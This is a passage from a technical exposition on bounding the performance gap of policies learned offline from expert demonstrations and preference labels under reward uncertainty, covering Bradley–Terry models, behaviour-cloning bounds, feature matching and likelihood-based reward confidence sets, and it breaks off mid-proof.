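# Bounding the performance gap of policies learned offline from expert demonstrations and preferences when the reward is uncertain

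## The two kinds of data and the gap to be bounded

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions that change its situation. It receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to maximise the total. Much of the theory assumes the reward is given, but even people who know a task well often struggle to express its goals as a correct formula. Demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task, and preferences, which are judgements about which of two recorded attempts is better, can be used instead. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite ChatGPT as an example of using both, since its developers first trained it to imitate curated responses and then fine-tuned it on human feedback.

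In the offline version of the problem, both datasets are complete before learning begins, and the learner cannot try anything out. The usual reason, which Jiang and Xie (2025) give in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, is that real people are part of the environment in medicine, education or customer service. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and a half-trained agent's early experiments could harm them. The learned policy is therefore untested, and theory has to supply an upper limit on how much it loses. Macuglia and colleagues write that earlier theory analysed imitation and preference learning separately. Their own analysis combines the two, but for a learner that collects preferences during learning.

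### The decision process

The setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, which runs for a fixed number of steps H. At step h the agent is in a state s_h and picks an action a_h, and the environment then draws the next state from a distribution P(· | s_h, a_h). These distributions are the dynamics of the process. The first state comes from a starting distribution d_0. A policy π assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions, and running π for H steps produces a trajectory τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H). A reward function r attaches a number to each state and action; write r(τ) for the sum along the trajectory. The return of a policy is the average of that sum:

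J(π, r) = E[ r(τ) ], with τ drawn by running π.

The true reward r* generates the preferences and is the standard for judging the policy, but the learner never sees it. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows a slightly more general reward that scores the trajectory as a whole. The best policy may then have to choose actions based on the whole history rather than the current state alone.

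Text generation is an especially simple case. *Online Knowledge Distillation with Reward Guidance* (Jia, 2025) studies how to train a small language model, the student, from a large one, the teacher. In its setup, the starting state is the prompt, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the text so far plus that token. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, and the only randomness comes from the prompt and the policy's choices. Because the state contains all the text so far, a score for the whole text can be treated as a reward on the last token.

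### Demonstrations, labelled pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The first dataset holds n trajectories from an expert policy π_E. They record states and actions and carry no rewards.

The second dataset holds N labelled pairs of trajectories. Each pair consists of a trajectory τ_0 drawn from a sampling policy μ0 and a trajectory τ_1 drawn from a sampling policy μ1. A labeller reports which is better, and the label is o = 1 if τ_1 wins and o = 0 otherwise. In the text setting both trajectories answer the same prompt, and Jia allows the labels to come from human annotators or another AI model. Neither μ0 nor μ1 has to be good or resemble the expert. In the online scheme of Macuglia and colleagues, the learner chooses pairs each round and can ask about whatever is still uncertain. A fixed dataset doesn't allow this, so what can be learned depends heavily on which trajectories μ0 and μ1 happened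 to produce.

To learn anything from the labels one needs an assumption about how they depend on the reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

Pr(τ_1 preferred to τ_0) = σ( r*(τ_1) − r*(τ_0) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the two trajectories have equal total reward, the labeller picks each with probability 0.5. If τ_1 is better by 1, the labeller prefers it with probability about 0.73, and picks the worse trajectory about 27 times in 100. A difference of 3 raises the probability of preferring τ_1 to about 0.95.

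We can also invert the formula to recover the reward difference, which is log(p / (1 − p)) if a labeller prefers τ_1 with probability p. The labeller's inconsistency therefore indicates how much better the preferred option is. A labeller who never errs would reveal only the order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and adds that the inference depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. The inference is also unreliable when one option is much better than the other. As the reward difference rises from 5 to 6, the probability changes by less than half a percentage point, so a tiny error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the reward difference.

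### The expert gap and the optimality gap

Let π̂ be the policy that the learner finally produces. There are two natural ways to say how much it loses:

expert gap = J(π_E, r*) − J(π̂, r*)

optimality gap = J(π*, r*) − J(π̂, r*)

Here π* is the best policy in Π, the class of policies the learner may choose from. The comparator policy is the one to the left of the minus sign. The two gaps agree when the expert is the best policy in Π, and otherwise they can differ, even in sign.

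Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1.5 and 0. The expert does not know about A. It writes B 80% of the time and C the rest of the time, so its return is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If the learner learns from the preferences that C is bad and always writes B, its return is 1.5. The expert gap is then 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is negative because the learned policy outperforms the expert. The optimality gap is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A perfect copy of the expert would have an expert gap of zero and an optimality gap of 0.8.

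The optimality gap equals the expert gap plus the expert's shortfall, J(π*, r*) − J(π_E, r*). The shortfall is 0.8 in the example, and even perfect imitation does not remove it. It can be negative if a small student is unable to represent its large teacher. Even the best student then performs worse than the teacher, so the expert gap stays positive however much data there is.

Theorems differ in which gap they bound. Jia trains the student to keep its worst-case expert gap small, but Jia's theorem bounds the optimality gap. Macuglia and colleagues assume an optimal expert, so the two gaps are the same. Zhan and colleagues bound the loss relative to any target policy that the data cover.

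### Why unlimited data can leave the reward uncertain

Even with infinitely many demonstrations and perfect knowledge of π_E, the learner could not work out r*. The simplest obstacle is the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then has return zero and is optimal, including the expert's. Skalse and colleagues, who credit this observation to Ng and Russell, show that ruling out the zero reward requires assuming that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so that any action the expert never takes must be suboptimal.

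Even so, much of the reward remains undetermined. An expert that always writes answer A is consistent with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, with 2, 0 and 1.5, and with 100, 0 and 0. Skalse and colleagues can recover only which actions are optimal in each state from such an expert, not how much worse the other actions are. The reward is even less constrained in states the expert never visits. The main restriction is that it must not make leaving the expert's path to reach those states worthwhile.

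Assuming that the expert is optimal can also cause errors. The imperfect expert of the last section mixes B and C. A learner that took this expert to be optimal would conclude that B and C are equally good and that A is no better, which rules out the true reward. Assuming only that the expert is near-optimal avoids this problem. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) then defines the feasible reward set, meaning all rewards that fit the feedback, as the rewards r for which J(π_E, r) ≥ max over π of J(π, r) − t. With t = 0.8, the set includes the true reward, along with many others.

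Preference data leave a different part of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the total of every H-step trajectory by cH. This leaves the differences between totals, and therefore the Bradley–Terry probabilities, unchanged, so no number of labels can reveal it. Labels also can't reveal a shift of reward from one step to another that keeps each trajectory's total the same, such as rewarding a good sentence at its first word instead of its last. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely long, discounted trajectories. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine their returns only up to an unknown constant shared by all trajectories.

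The added constant is hidden because the trajectories have equal length. If one had three steps and the other five, adding c to the reward of every step would change the difference between their returns by 2c. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons between fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, since comparing a single step with an empty fragment gives that step's reward directly.

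The added constant does not affect the gaps, because it raises J(π, r) by cH for every policy and cancels in the subtraction. It does matter for an algorithm that scores one policy by its return alone, so Zhan and colleagues subtract the return of a fixed reference distribution before they compare rewards. In a fixed environment, unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible trajectories would be enough to find an optimal policy.

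Harmful uncertainty comes from data that fall short of this ideal. There may be few labels, the labels may show only how trajectories rank, or μ0 and μ1 may never produce the trajectories that matter. Combining demonstrations with preferences helps because a reward then has to fit both. For example, the zero reward does not fit the preferences if a labeller prefers one trajectory to another more than half of the time. But a wide range of rewards can still fit both kinds of data.

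In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, an agent drives for five steps along a three-lane road on which it may meet a ball, a square or a triangle. A person called Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner must estimate how much better always steering right is than always steering left, by Alice's values. The true answer is 0.39. The learner receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, and each comparison shows only which option is better, not by how much. The rewards that fit all six pieces of feedback put the answer anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so the feedback is not enough to tell which policy is better. Lazzati and Metelli used the exact policies and dynamics, so none of this spread is sampling noise. Guessing the midpoint, 0.2, limits the error to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits, as they say most existing methods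 do, could double that error.

### What a bound "with probability 1 − δ" promises

Theorems in this field typically bound the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a quantity that depends on n, N and δ. The probability is over the random draw of the data. If one repeated the data collection many times and reran the learner each time, the bound would fail in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

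Jiang and Xie start from the simplest instance, Hoeffding's inequality. If we estimate an error rate from n independent test cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ) of the truth. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.043. Lowering δ to 0.01 widens the margin only to about 0.051, whereas halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Most of the bounds in this subject similarly require much more additional data for greater precision than for greater confidence.

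The guarantee holds only if labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward lies in the reward class that the learner considers; otherwise, a small δ gives no protection. The rate can also be misleading, and Jiang and Xie warn against treating everything except the sample size as a constant. Their example is a standard method that reweights recorded trajectories to estimate the return of a different policy. Its error shrinks like 1/√n, but the bound divides n by a factor that can grow exponentially with the horizon H. If the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the policy being evaluated is deterministic, the factor is 2^H, which exceeds 10^15 at H = 50.

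Some of the loss may remain even when sampling error is negligible. The guarantee of Lazzati and Metelli has the form I + ε with probability 1 − δ, where ε is the sampling error, which more data can make arbitrarily small, and I is the worst-case loss that remains because several rewards fit the feedback. On Alice's road, I is 0.82, and only a new kind of feedback or further comparisons would reduce it.

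A bound on the gap of a policy learned from both datasets has to account for four things. Demonstration error arises because n trajectories show the expert only approximately. Reward uncertainty is the spread among the rewards that still fit the preferences. Coverage is the factor by which that spread can grow between the labelled pairs and the comparison that matters, and dynamics error comes from estimating P. Schematically:

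gap ≤ demonstration error + coverage × reward uncertainty + dynamics error

Some of the terms vanish in particular settings. Jia takes the teacher's policy as given and works with text, so only the middle term remains. Zhan and colleagues use no demonstrations but extend their analysis to unknown dynamics. Macuglia and colleagues use the demonstrations to estimate both the expert and the dynamics, and both errors shrink like 1/√n.

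Adding the terms can overstate the gap, because errors can cancel. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a one-step example with two actions. A cautious planner that knows the true reward but estimates the dynamics picks the wrong action and loses 0.4. A planner that also estimates the reward picks the right action, because its two errors cancel.

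## What expert demonstrations guarantee on their own

With the n demonstrations and no preferences, the learner can copy the expert's actions, which requires an assumption about the kind of policy the expert follows. Or it can look for a policy that does as well as the expert under every reward in some class, which requires an assumption about the reward. In both cases, the theory bounds the expert gap rather than the optimality gap.

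### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning fits a policy by supervised learning, with the states in the demonstrations as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs. When the policy is run, its own actions determine which states it reaches, so one mistake may take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple version of this argument, which they credit to Ross and Bagnell. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the expert is deterministic, and the learner deviates from it with probability ε at each step. Suppose also that the learner earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. That mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs at most H − t + 1, so

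expert gap ≤ Σ_t ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ min{ H, εH² }.

With ε = 0.001, the sum is about 4.9 for a horizon of H = 100 and about 18.8 for H = 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake lost only one step's reward, the loss would be 0.1 for H = 100 and 0.2 for H = 200.

How small ε is depends on the data. Rajaraman and colleagues study the tabular case, in which there is a finite set S of states and the learner memorises what the expert did in each state at each step. It copies the expert wherever it can and acts arbitrarily elsewhere, so all its errors come from states missing from the data. If the expert visits a state at step t with probability p, all n trajectories miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Its average contribution to the error at that step is therefore p(1 − p)^n, which is always below 1/n, because common states almost certainly appear in the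 data and rare ones seldom matter. Adding up the |S| states gives an error of at most |S|/n, and putting this in place of ε gives

average expert gap ≲ min{ H, |S|H²/n },

where ≲ hides a constant factor. With 100 states and H = 50, and ignoring the constant, the learner needs about 50,000 demonstrations to bring the loss down to 5, a tenth of the largest possible return. The number of actions does not matter, since seeing the right action once is enough however many wrong ones there are. If the expert randomises, the learner can copy the observed action frequencies, and the bound grows only by a factor of log n.

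No other algorithm can do much better in this setting. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a decision process and a deterministic expert for which the average loss is at least of order |S|H²/n. This holds even if the learner can act in the environment for n episodes and query the expert during them. In a state it has never visited, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it can't plan a way back. An earlier example by Ross and Bagnell, in which a learner with error rate ε can lose εH², is less conclusive because cloning solves it perfectly after a single demonstration.

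Knowing the dynamics helps. When the dynamics are known and the expert is deterministic, an algorithm from Rajaraman and colleagues has loss at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/n. Model-based imitation is meant to gain the same advantage from estimated dynamics.

### When the horizon drops out

A tabular learner has to learn every state at every step separately. A neural network usually applies the same parameters at every step, so what it learns early in a trajectory carries over to later steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners that share parameters in this way. The paper assumes realizability, meaning that a finite policy class Π contains the expert. The learner chooses the policy in Π that gives the demonstrated actions the highest likelihood. This minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a_h | s_h) over the data. Developers use the same loss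 to train language models to predict text.

Let R be an upper limit on the total reward of a trajectory. The older analysis of cloning, which counts mistaken actions, gives a bound of order RH log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues remove the H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_E, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million policies, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.014 regardless of trajectory length.

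The proof counts faulty trajectories instead of faulty steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once along a trajectory. Disagreeing lowers a trajectory's total reward by at most R, so the gap is at most Rρ. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the trajectory, because a trajectory on which the two agree throughout has the same probability either way. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's, which caused the compounding in the tabular argument, therefore does not increase the bound. Foster and colleagues show that ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Maximising the likelihood of the actions is the same as fitting a distribution to whole trajectories, and standard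 results limit the error of such a fit to 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n in squared Hellinger distance. The older analysis bounded the average error per step by about log(|Π|/δ)/n and then had to multiply by H to cover the whole trajectory.

The horizon can return through R or through log |Π|. Writing Π_1 for the policies available at a single step, and leaving out constants and δ, the bounds are:

| | Total reward stays bounded as H grows | Reward of up to 1 at every step (R = H) |
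|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | log\|Π\| / n | H log\|Π\| / n |
| Separate policy for every step | H log\|Π_1\| / n | H² log\|Π_1\| / n |

A maths problem that a grader marks right or wrong at the end belongs in the upper left cell. The tabular learner belongs in the lower right cell, so the H² lower bound does not contradict the new result. Foster and colleagues prove that when every step has its own reward, a loss of order H/n is unavoidable even if Π contains just two policies.

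The term log |Π| can also be very large. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has log |Π| of about 22 million, so with R = 1 the bound would be trivial below roughly 180 million demonstrations. Finer measures of complexity can replace this count. For example, for policies that depend linearly on d parameters, the loss is of order Rd/n up to logarithmic factors.

If the expert randomises, the rate slows from 1/n to 1/√n, and the leading term becomes √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices of action affect its return. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a loss of order σ/√n occurs with probability at least 1/8. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a faster rate for random experts, but it bounds the average gap, in which lucky and unlucky deviations can cancel.

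The other condition is realizability. If the best policy in Π disagrees with a deterministic expert at a fraction ε' of steps, behavior cloning that minimizes the number of mistaken actions has an extra loss of order RHε'. This loss grows with the horizon, and more data cannot reduce it.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction. They cloned experts in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider, rescaling rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1. The loss did not grow significantly with H in these tasks, but it did in a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute the growth to the fact that longer sequences need a more complex policy, which corresponds to a larger log |Π|.

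### Experts who make occasional mistakes

On this analysis, a learner with a fixed dataset does about as well in the worst case as one that can question the expert, provided the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, show that this changes if the demonstrator sometimes slips and the learner should match what the demonstrator does without slips. In their model a clean expert π_E picks the action with probability 1 − η, and with probability η the action comes from a noise distribution ν. The demonstrations therefore come from a noisy expert,

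π_η = (1 − η) π_E + η ν.

Ordinary cloning still matches the noisy expert at the rate of Foster and colleagues, but matching the clean expert is much harder. The chance that a demonstration contains no slip is (1 − η)^H, which is about one in 170 for η = 0.05 and H = 100. If a single slip leads away from the states the clean expert would visit, only demonstrations without a slip show what to do near the end.

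Even a learner that knows η and ν exactly, and corrects for them, needs many more demonstrations. For deterministic clean policies, the analysis of Sriraman and colleagues gives

J(π_E, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≲ R (1 − η)^(−(H+2)) log(|Π|/δ) / n.

At η = 0.05 the extra factor is about 190 for H = 100 and about 32,000 for H = 200. The factor stays close to 1 when η is much smaller than 1/H, so a rare typo in a short answer does little harm. Sriraman and colleagues also construct a process with three actions in which any offline method needs exponentially many demonstrations. If η and ν are unknown, it may be impossible to tell the expert's habits from its slips.

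Querying the expert during learning avoids the exponential factor. The learner generates the trajectory and the noisy expert labels each state, so an expert error corrupts one label but does not affect later states. In one experiment, a small language model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step, using an expert that made its first error with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote random tokens after that. The model learned nothing by cloning, even with over a million expert interactions. The online method suggested by the theory reached perfect accuracy, but two standard online methods failed.

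A learner with fixed datasets can't ask such questions. Its preference data could still help if the labelled pairs show how bad the expert's mistakes are, but the noisy-expert theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Matching features instead of actions

All the bounds so far require the learner to predict the expert's actions. If we know enough about the reward, it is sufficient to reproduce what the reward measures. Suppose every candidate reward has the form r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ is a known list of d features, each between 0 and 1, and w is an unknown list of weights. When driving, the features might record speed and distance from the kerb. The feature expectation of a policy is

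μ(π) = E[ Σ_h φ(s_h, a_h) ], with the trajectory drawn by running π,

and because averages are linear, J(π, r) = w · μ(π). The expert gap is therefore

J(π_E, r*) − J(π̂, r*) = w* · ( μ(π_E) − μ(π̂) ) ≤ Σ_i |w*_i| · |μ_i(π_E) − μ_i(π̂)|.

If the learner's and the expert's feature expectations differ by at most ε in every entry, and the absolute values of the reward's feature weights w sum to at most B, the performance gap is at most Bε. This holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't need to know the true weights. Abbeel and Ng based their 2004 apprenticeship learning method on this argument.

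The learner does not know μ(π_E) exactly, but it can average the features over the demonstrations. Each entry is then an average of n independent numbers between 0 and H. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all d entries together shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one is within H√(log(2d/δ)/(2n)) of the truth. A policy that matches the average to within ε therefore satisfies, for B = 1,

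expert gap ≤ ε + H√( log(2d/δ) / (2n) ).

With ten features, H = 20, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 1.1, while the largest possible return is 20. The bound does not depend on the number of states and holds for any expert policy. However, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, the features must capture everything the reward depends on, and the learner needs the dynamics to compute μ(π̂).

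Matching leaves some performance unused if we know that every feature is desirable. Syed and Schapire (2007) treat the problem as a game, which Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. The learner picks a policy, possibly a random mixture, and an opponent picks weights. For non-negative weights that add up to 1, the learner's guaranteed advantage over the expert is

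v = max over π of min over w of w · ( μ(π) − μ(π_E) ).

The value v can't be negative if the learner can copy the expert, because copying makes the difference zero for every w. But v can be positive. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5), and two other policies have (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Each is worse than the expert on one feature, but a mixture that runs the first policy 4/9 of the time and the second the rest of the time has about (0.62, 0.62), so it beats the expert by about 0.12 whatever the weights are. If each feature could be either good or bad, the opponent could choose weights that penalize any difference from the expert, so v would be zero and the learner could do no better than match the expert.

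The learner can solve the game with repeated planning. In round t it computes the best policy π_t for the current weights w_t, and then shifts weight towards the features on which π_t compares worst with the expert. Each round's advantage is at least v, since an opponent who has to commit first cannot hold the learner below that. Standard theory of such multiplicative updates shows that, after T rounds, the average advantage under the changing weights exceeds the average under any fixed w by at most order H√(log d/T). If π̂ picks one of π_1, …, π_T at random at the start of each run, then for every w

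w · ( μ(π̂) − μ(π_E) ) ≥ v − order H√(log d/T).

The expert gap is then at most −v plus this remainder plus the error from estimating μ(π_E). Minimax imitation with preferences uses the same game but restricts the opponent to rewards that fit the preference labels.

### A small reward class and an arbitrary demonstrator

The game also covers rewards that are not linear in any natural feature. If the reward class 𝓡 is finite, each candidate reward can be treated as its own feature, so d = |𝓡|. Joshi and colleagues study this case for question answering, treating a whole answer as a single action with a reward between 0 and 1. A maths problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method and wording. Assuming a small policy class therefore requires modelling how a particular person writes solutions, while assuming a small reward class requires modelling only what makes a solution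 correct.

When the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small reward class is also formally weaker than assuming a small policy class. One can turn any small policy class into an equally small reward class by assigning each policy a reward function that is 1 for the answers it might produce and 0 for the rest. A small reward class does not imply a small class of optimal policies, because even one reward function with several correct answers per question allows infinitely many optimal demonstrators.

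Maximum likelihood works well when the expert belongs to a small policy class, but it can fail when the only assumption is that the reward is one of a few candidates. Suppose there are infinitely many questions, each with possible answers 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards. Under the first, which is the true reward, only 0 is correct. Under the second, both answers are correct. The demonstrator always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to every question in the dataset and 1 to every other question is optimal under the second reward and fits the data perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it. If nearly all later questions are new, that policy will nearly always be wrong.

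Allowing only one policy per reward, which picks uniformly among the answers that the reward counts as correct, does not always prevent this. Suppose one question has 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct. A rival reward accepts 10 answers, only one of which is correct, and the demonstrator always gives that one. The rival's policy gives this answer with probability 1/10, while the true reward's policy gives it with probability 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival's policy however many demonstrations there are, and that policy answers correctly only 10% of the time.

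The method of Joshi and colleagues keeps a weight for each reward, starting at 1. For each question in the dataset, it does the following:

1. It chooses the answer with the greatest total weight of rewards that accept it.
2. It looks at the demonstrated answer and sets to zero the weight of every reward that rejects it.
3. Among the remaining rewards, it doubles the weight of those that reject the answer it chose itself.

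In both examples this learner gives the demonstrated answer, since both rewards accept it. In general it makes at most log₂ |𝓡| mistakes on any sequence of questions with correct demonstrations, so it makes at most 19 when 𝓡 contains a million rewards.

The learner's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total never rises above |𝓡|. The true reward's weight never falls, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, so 2^M ≤ |𝓡|. Without the doubling, a learner that only discards rejected rewards and takes a majority vote can make a number of mistakes proportional to |𝓡|.

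To answer new questions, the learner picks at random one of the policies it held during this pass through the data. With a gentler update that also handles graded rewards, Joshi and colleagues prove that if the demonstrations are optimal, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expert gap ≤ ( 16 log|𝓡| + 12 log(2/δ) ) / n.

For a million rewards, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.027. If the demonstrator's optimality gap is at most Δ, there is also a term of order √(Δ log(|𝓡|/δ)/n). Setting Δ = 1 allows any demonstrator and gives about the rate that Joshi and colleagues derive from Syed and Schapire's method.

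The result extends to longer decision processes with deterministic transitions, including text generation, but not directly to those with random transitions. As stated, the method must track every reward in 𝓡, which is impossible for a class as large as all settings of a neural network. The method does well without identifying the true reward because its guarantee covers every reward in the class under which the demonstrations are good.

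### What demonstrations reveal about the reward

Before preferences can narrow down the feasible reward set, the learner needs a way to compute it from the demonstrations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the set by linear inequalities in an infinite process where a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k, with γ < 1. Let d_E(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the expert spends taking action a in state s. A reward r makes the expert ε-optimal exactly when there is a function v of the state such that

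v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) v(s') for every s and a, and

(1 − γ) E[ v(s_0) ] − Σ_(s,a) d_E(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ ε.

The first line forces v(s) to be at least the best return achievable from s. The second then requires the expert's return to be within ε of that best return. Both are linear in r and v, so a standard linear program can search the set, and a related program can include preferences as extra constraints.

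These inequalities contain P and d_E, which an offline learner has to estimate. There was little theory on how to do this in 2023, when *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* listed learning rewards from a fixed set of expert trajectories among the standard settings that still lacked theoretical results.

Part of the difficulty was that earlier work required the expert's action to be optimal in every state, but a dataset contains no information about what the expert would do in states it never reaches. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore proposes a larger set of rewards, which requires only that some optimal policy take the expert's actions in every state the expert does reach. If the expert is deterministic, such a policy never leaves those states, so it produces the same trajectories as the expert and has an expert gap of zero. For our purposes,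 the weaker requirement is as good as the stronger one as long as the learner finds that policy and not another one that is optimal for the same reward.

Kim and colleagues extend the feasible set to several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator k is declared to have a return within ε_k of the best, and the learner keeps only the rewards consistent with every declaration. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and it certainly shrinks the set if ε' < α/|Z|, where ε' is the new demonstrator's declared level, α is the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and |Z| is the number of pairs already visited. If the new demonstrator spends 10% of its time on new pairs and the others have visited 20, ε' must be below 0.005 to meet this condition. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because Kim and colleagues scale rewards to sum to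 1 over all state-action pairs.

They also bound how far the remaining rewards can be from making the truly optimal demonstrator look optimal. The worst-case shortfall is at most

min over mixtures of demonstrators of ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε ),

where d and ε are the mixture's average behaviour and average declared level, and d* is the behaviour of the optimal demonstrator. Two people who each do half of a task well can therefore be as informative as one good all-rounder, if their average resembles optimal behaviour. With this scaling, though, a bound of 0.06 is weak in a process with 1,000 state-action pairs, where the average reward is 0.001.

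Another theorem does not require any demonstrator or mixture to be near-optimal. If a demonstrator's actual shortfall is close to its declared level, any reward that would make the shortfall much larger contradicts that level and can be ruled out. Even poor demonstrations can therefore exclude wrong rewards when their declared levels are accurate and varied enough. Both results require that no declared level be lower than the actual shortfall, because a level set too low can exclude the true reward.

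A constant reward is consistent with the demonstrations of any number of experts because, like the zero reward, it makes every policy optimal. The bound on the shortfall does not exclude it, and a learner that selected it could return any policy. The learner therefore has to choose a policy by its performance across all the rewards consistent with the demonstrations, as in Syed and Schapire's game, or obtain data that exclude such rewards.

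## Building a confidence set of rewards from preferences

Unlike demonstrations, preference labels can rule out constant rewards. But the labels are noisy and finite in number, so they do not identify a single reward. The learner therefore keeps a confidence set of all rewards that fit the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The set should be large enough to contain the true reward r*, and small enough that reward differences are nearly the same for every reward in it.

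### Keeping every reward that fits almost as well as the best

Zhan and colleagues give the procedure, and Jia adopts it. The learner chooses a reward class 𝓡, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given size. For each r in 𝓡, it computes the log-likelihood of the N labels,

The log-likelihood of the observed preferences under a reward r is L(r) = Σ_n log P_r(o_n), where o_n is the nth preference label, P_r(o = 1) = σ( r(τ_1) − r(τ_0) ) is the probability that trajectory τ_1 is preferred to τ_0, σ is the logistic function, and P_r(o = 0) = 1 − P_r(o = 1).

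It finds the reward r̂ with the highest log-likelihood, and then keeps every reward that comes within ζ of it:

𝓡_ζ = { r in 𝓡 : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }.

Suppose the dataset compares the same two trajectories, A and B, 100 times, and A wins 60 of the comparisons. Only the difference x = r(A) − r(B) affects the likelihood. Let 𝓡 contain five candidates for x. The best fit is x = 0.5, and the other candidates fall short of it by these amounts:

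| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in log-likelihood | 23.9 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.9 |

With a slack of 4.6, the confidence set is {0, 0.5, 1}, so the learner can be confident that A is at least as good as B, but not that A is better. If A had won 600 comparisons out of 1,000, every shortfall would be ten times as large, and only x = 0.5 would remain in the set. The set shrinks because the shortfalls grow with N while the slack stays the same.

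For linear rewards r(τ) = θ · φ(τ), the set has a simple approximate shape. Let θ̂ be the weights of r̂, Δφ_n the difference in features between the two trajectories of pair n, and p_n the fitted probability that τ_1 wins. Close to θ̂,

L(r̂) − L(r) ≈ ½ Σ_n p_n (1 − p_n) ( (θ − θ̂) · Δφ_n )²,

provided θ̂ does not lie on the boundary of the class. The set is then roughly an ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions where many pairs differ and wide where few do. Suppose 9,900 pairs differ by 1 in one feature only, 100 pairs differ by 1 in another feature only, and all the probabilities are near 0.5. With a slack of 9.9, the first weight can deviate from its estimate by about 0.09 and the second by about 0.9.

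Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a confidence ellipsoid directly from the features. Zhan and colleagues' likelihood-based confidence set does not need features, so it also works for neural networks and for rewards defined on whole trajectories.

### Which rewards to consider

Realizability here means that r* lies in 𝓡. Because the labels depend only on reward differences, it is enough for 𝓡 to contain some reward that differs from r* by the same constant on every trajectory.

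Without realizability, the confidence set can shrink to a wrong reward as data accumulates. If the true difference between A and B is 3, A wins about 95% of comparisons. The closest of the five candidates is x = 1, and with enough labels it is the only one left in the set. The learner then underestimates the difference by 2, and collecting more labels does not reduce this error.

A larger class is more likely to contain r*, but also more likely to contain a wrong reward that fits the labels by chance. Enlarging a finite class loosens the error bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size. The usual classes are all infinite, and for them the bound depends on how many distinguishable rewards they contain.

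### Why the members of the set are close to the true reward

The proof has the same three steps as the proofs of Jia's lemmas. The constants are explicit for a finite class. We assume that r* lies in 𝓡, the pairs are independent draws from μ0 and μ1, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The first step shows how much slack keeps r* in the set. For a candidate r, let

Z_r = exp( L(r) − L(r*) ) = Π_n P_r(o_n) / P_r*(o_n),

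which measures how much better r explains the labels than r* does. Since r* generates the labels, the average of each factor is

P_r*(1) · P_r(1)/P_r*(1) + P_r*(0) · P_r(0)/P_r*(0) = P_r(1) + P_r(0) = 1,

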